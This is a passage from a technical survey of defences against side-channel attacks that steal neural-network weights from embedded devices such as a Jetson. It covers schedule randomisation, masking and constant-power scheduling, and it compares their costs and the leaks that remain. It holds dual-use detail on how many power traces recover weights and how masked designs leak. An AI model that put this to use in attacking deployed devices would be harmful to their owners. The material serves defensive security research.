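Puškáč and colleagues tested the repaired version against correlation analysis, but gave only a mathematical argument that it resists the single-trace attack. The disguise also cannot hide a remainder of zero, because zero times any secret number is still zero. For a list of 100 items, an attacker would therefore recognise a zero remainder in about four steps per shuffle on average, which reveals only a little about the order.

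The original attack may not work on a Jetson, because its CPU has a hardware divider and runs much faster than the M0+. A developer can also avoid the division by storing 16 versions of a network and choosing one with four random bits, although the memory addresses the device then reads could still reveal the choice.

### Deadlines limit how far work can move

If inference can take up to 20 of the 33 milliseconds available for each video frame, and more urgent tasks up to 5, the device can delay the inference by at most 8 milliseconds.

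Real-time systems such as drones and cars have many tasks with fixed deadlines. Normally, the most urgent ready task runs first. The TaskShuffler method instead picks a ready task at random, as long as every task can still meet its deadline. This is meant to stop an attacker who has hijacked one task from predicting when another will run.

Nasri, Chantem and colleagues, in *On the Pitfalls and Vulnerabilities of Schedule Randomization against Schedule-Based Attacks*, simulated this defence on random sets of tasks modelled on car software. They considered three kinds of attack:

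| Attack | When the hijacked task has to run | Average success despite randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior | Just before the victim, for example to change its input | 38% |
| Posterior | After the victim, for example to change its output | 60% |
| Pincer | Both before and after, for example to see how the victim changed the cache | 30% |

Randomisation performed no better than fixed priorities in most cases, and sometimes worse. If the victim is the most urgent task, fixed priorities make it run as soon as its input arrives, whereas a random choice sometimes lets a less urgent task run first.

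The percentages overstate the danger, because Nasri and colleagues counted every opportunity for an attack as a successful one. They also argue that there is no valid measure of a random schedule's security. Entropy, the usual measure, describes how much the schedules vary but does not account for what an attacker can learn by watching earlier tasks.

Finer randomisation can also add a lot of scheduling overhead. In a drone case study, a method that chose a new task in every time slot called the scheduler 4,320 times per job, compared with 1.5 times under fixed priorities.

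Langer, in *Scheduling Obfuscation*, objects that randomisation uses up the spare time a system needs to absorb unexpected delays. Suppose the camera overheats and its clock slows by a quarter, so that inference takes 27 milliseconds instead of 20. This still fits into the frame with the 5 milliseconds for urgent tasks, but if the scheduler has already used the 8-millisecond allowance for randomisation, the camera misses its deadline. Langer prefers to isolate tasks and limit their permissions.

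The later paper *Partition-Oblivious Real-Time Hierarchical Scheduling* responds to some of these concerns with two methods for systems that divide tasks into groups. TimeDice randomises the order of the groups and guarantees that each still gets the time it needs. Blinder instead makes the order of tasks within a group completely predictable, so that one group can't signal to another by influencing that order. Blinder works only if the tasks have no access to a physical clock.

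None of these studies involves a neural network on a GPU, and an attacker with a probe doesn't need to run a task before or after the victim. But the deadline problem applies to any Jetson with a fixed frame rate, and the pincer attack is relevant wherever a hostile program shares the device with the network.

### What masking and constant power can hide

Masking protects the values themselves by splitting each one into random shares. To hide an 8-bit weight of 37, the device can draw a random first share, such as 200, and store 93 as the second, because 200 + 93 = 293, which is 37 after subtracting 256. It multiplies each share by the input separately and draws new shares for the next inference. Since each share on its own is random, a reading that depends on only one of them reveals nothing about the weight.

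An attacker can still combine readings of both shares. Dubey and colleagues demonstrated this on an FPGA with 32 copies of a small masked circuit. With 500,000 traces, a test of single moments found no leak, while a test for leaks involving both shares found a clear one. If the noise variance doubles, an ordinary attack needs about twice as many traces, but an attack on two shares needs about four times as many. Masking could therefore be particularly strong on a noisy GPU.

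Masking is also easy to get wrong. If one share overwrites the other in a register, the number of bits that flip depends on both. A version of Dubey and colleagues' circuit that used fewer resources began to leak after about 270,000 traces, because signals arriving at slightly different times briefly recombined the shares. Puškáč and colleagues cite a later attack that used heat-induced changes in power to break another masked design for neural networks.

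The cost varies widely:

| Masked design | Run time | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA network with one-bit weights (Dubey and colleagues) | 1.03 times | 4.7 times as many look-up tables |
| Accelerator for dense layers (Maji and colleagues) | 1.4 times | 1.64 times |
| RISC-V processor with masked inference | About 2 times | Not stated |
| General-purpose processor | 141 times | Not stated |

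Ganesan and colleagues report the last three results. A developer who adds masking to a Jetson in software can't enlarge the circuit, so the overhead would mainly be longer run time.

Constant-power scheduling instead aims to hide where one layer ends and the next begins in a power trace. One proposal would change the GPU's hardware scheduler to keep power consistent throughout the network. Data dependence limits how much work the scheduler can move between layers, so it may have to fill low-power periods with dummy work. If running a network draws 8 watts for 6 milliseconds and 4 watts for another 4 milliseconds, keeping power at 8 watts throughout takes 25% more energy.

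Even if total power stays constant, a probe that measures only part of the chip may still pick up information. Dubey and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on a carefully balanced encryption circuit. Small differences between weights would probably remain detectable too, because hiding them would require keeping power constant to within a few bit flips.

The defences therefore hide different things:

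| Defence | Order of layers | Total work | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within layers | Visible | Visible | Harder to recover, unless combining works |
| Random delays | Visible | Visible, though single run times vary | Harder to recover until the attacker realigns the traces |
| Constant-power scheduling | Hidden from a meter that measures total power | Run time and memory use visible | Probably still recoverable |
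| Masking | Visible | Visible | Protected unless the attacker combines shares |

### Combinations tested so far

The best-tested combination of masking and shuffling is still Dubey and colleagues' FPGA design, which withstood 3 million traces. They argue that a defence for neural networks needs to withstand only a few million traces, because with that many queries an attacker could build a similar network from the original's answers alone. This argument is less convincing for a camera that never shows its owner the network's exact outputs.

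Puškáč and colleagues leave two further combinations to future work: shuffling with random delays, and either of these with masking.

In measurements on real GPUs, disguising power use has given modest protection. *Side Channel Analysis and Resiliency Targeting Accelerators* describes a simulator that helps developers add disguising instructions to GPU code. In its encryption tests, the disguise halved the signal-to-noise ratio and doubled the number of traces an attacker needed. If the same held for *Kraken*'s attack on the Orin Nano, the attacker would need about 200,000 traces per weight instead of 100,000.
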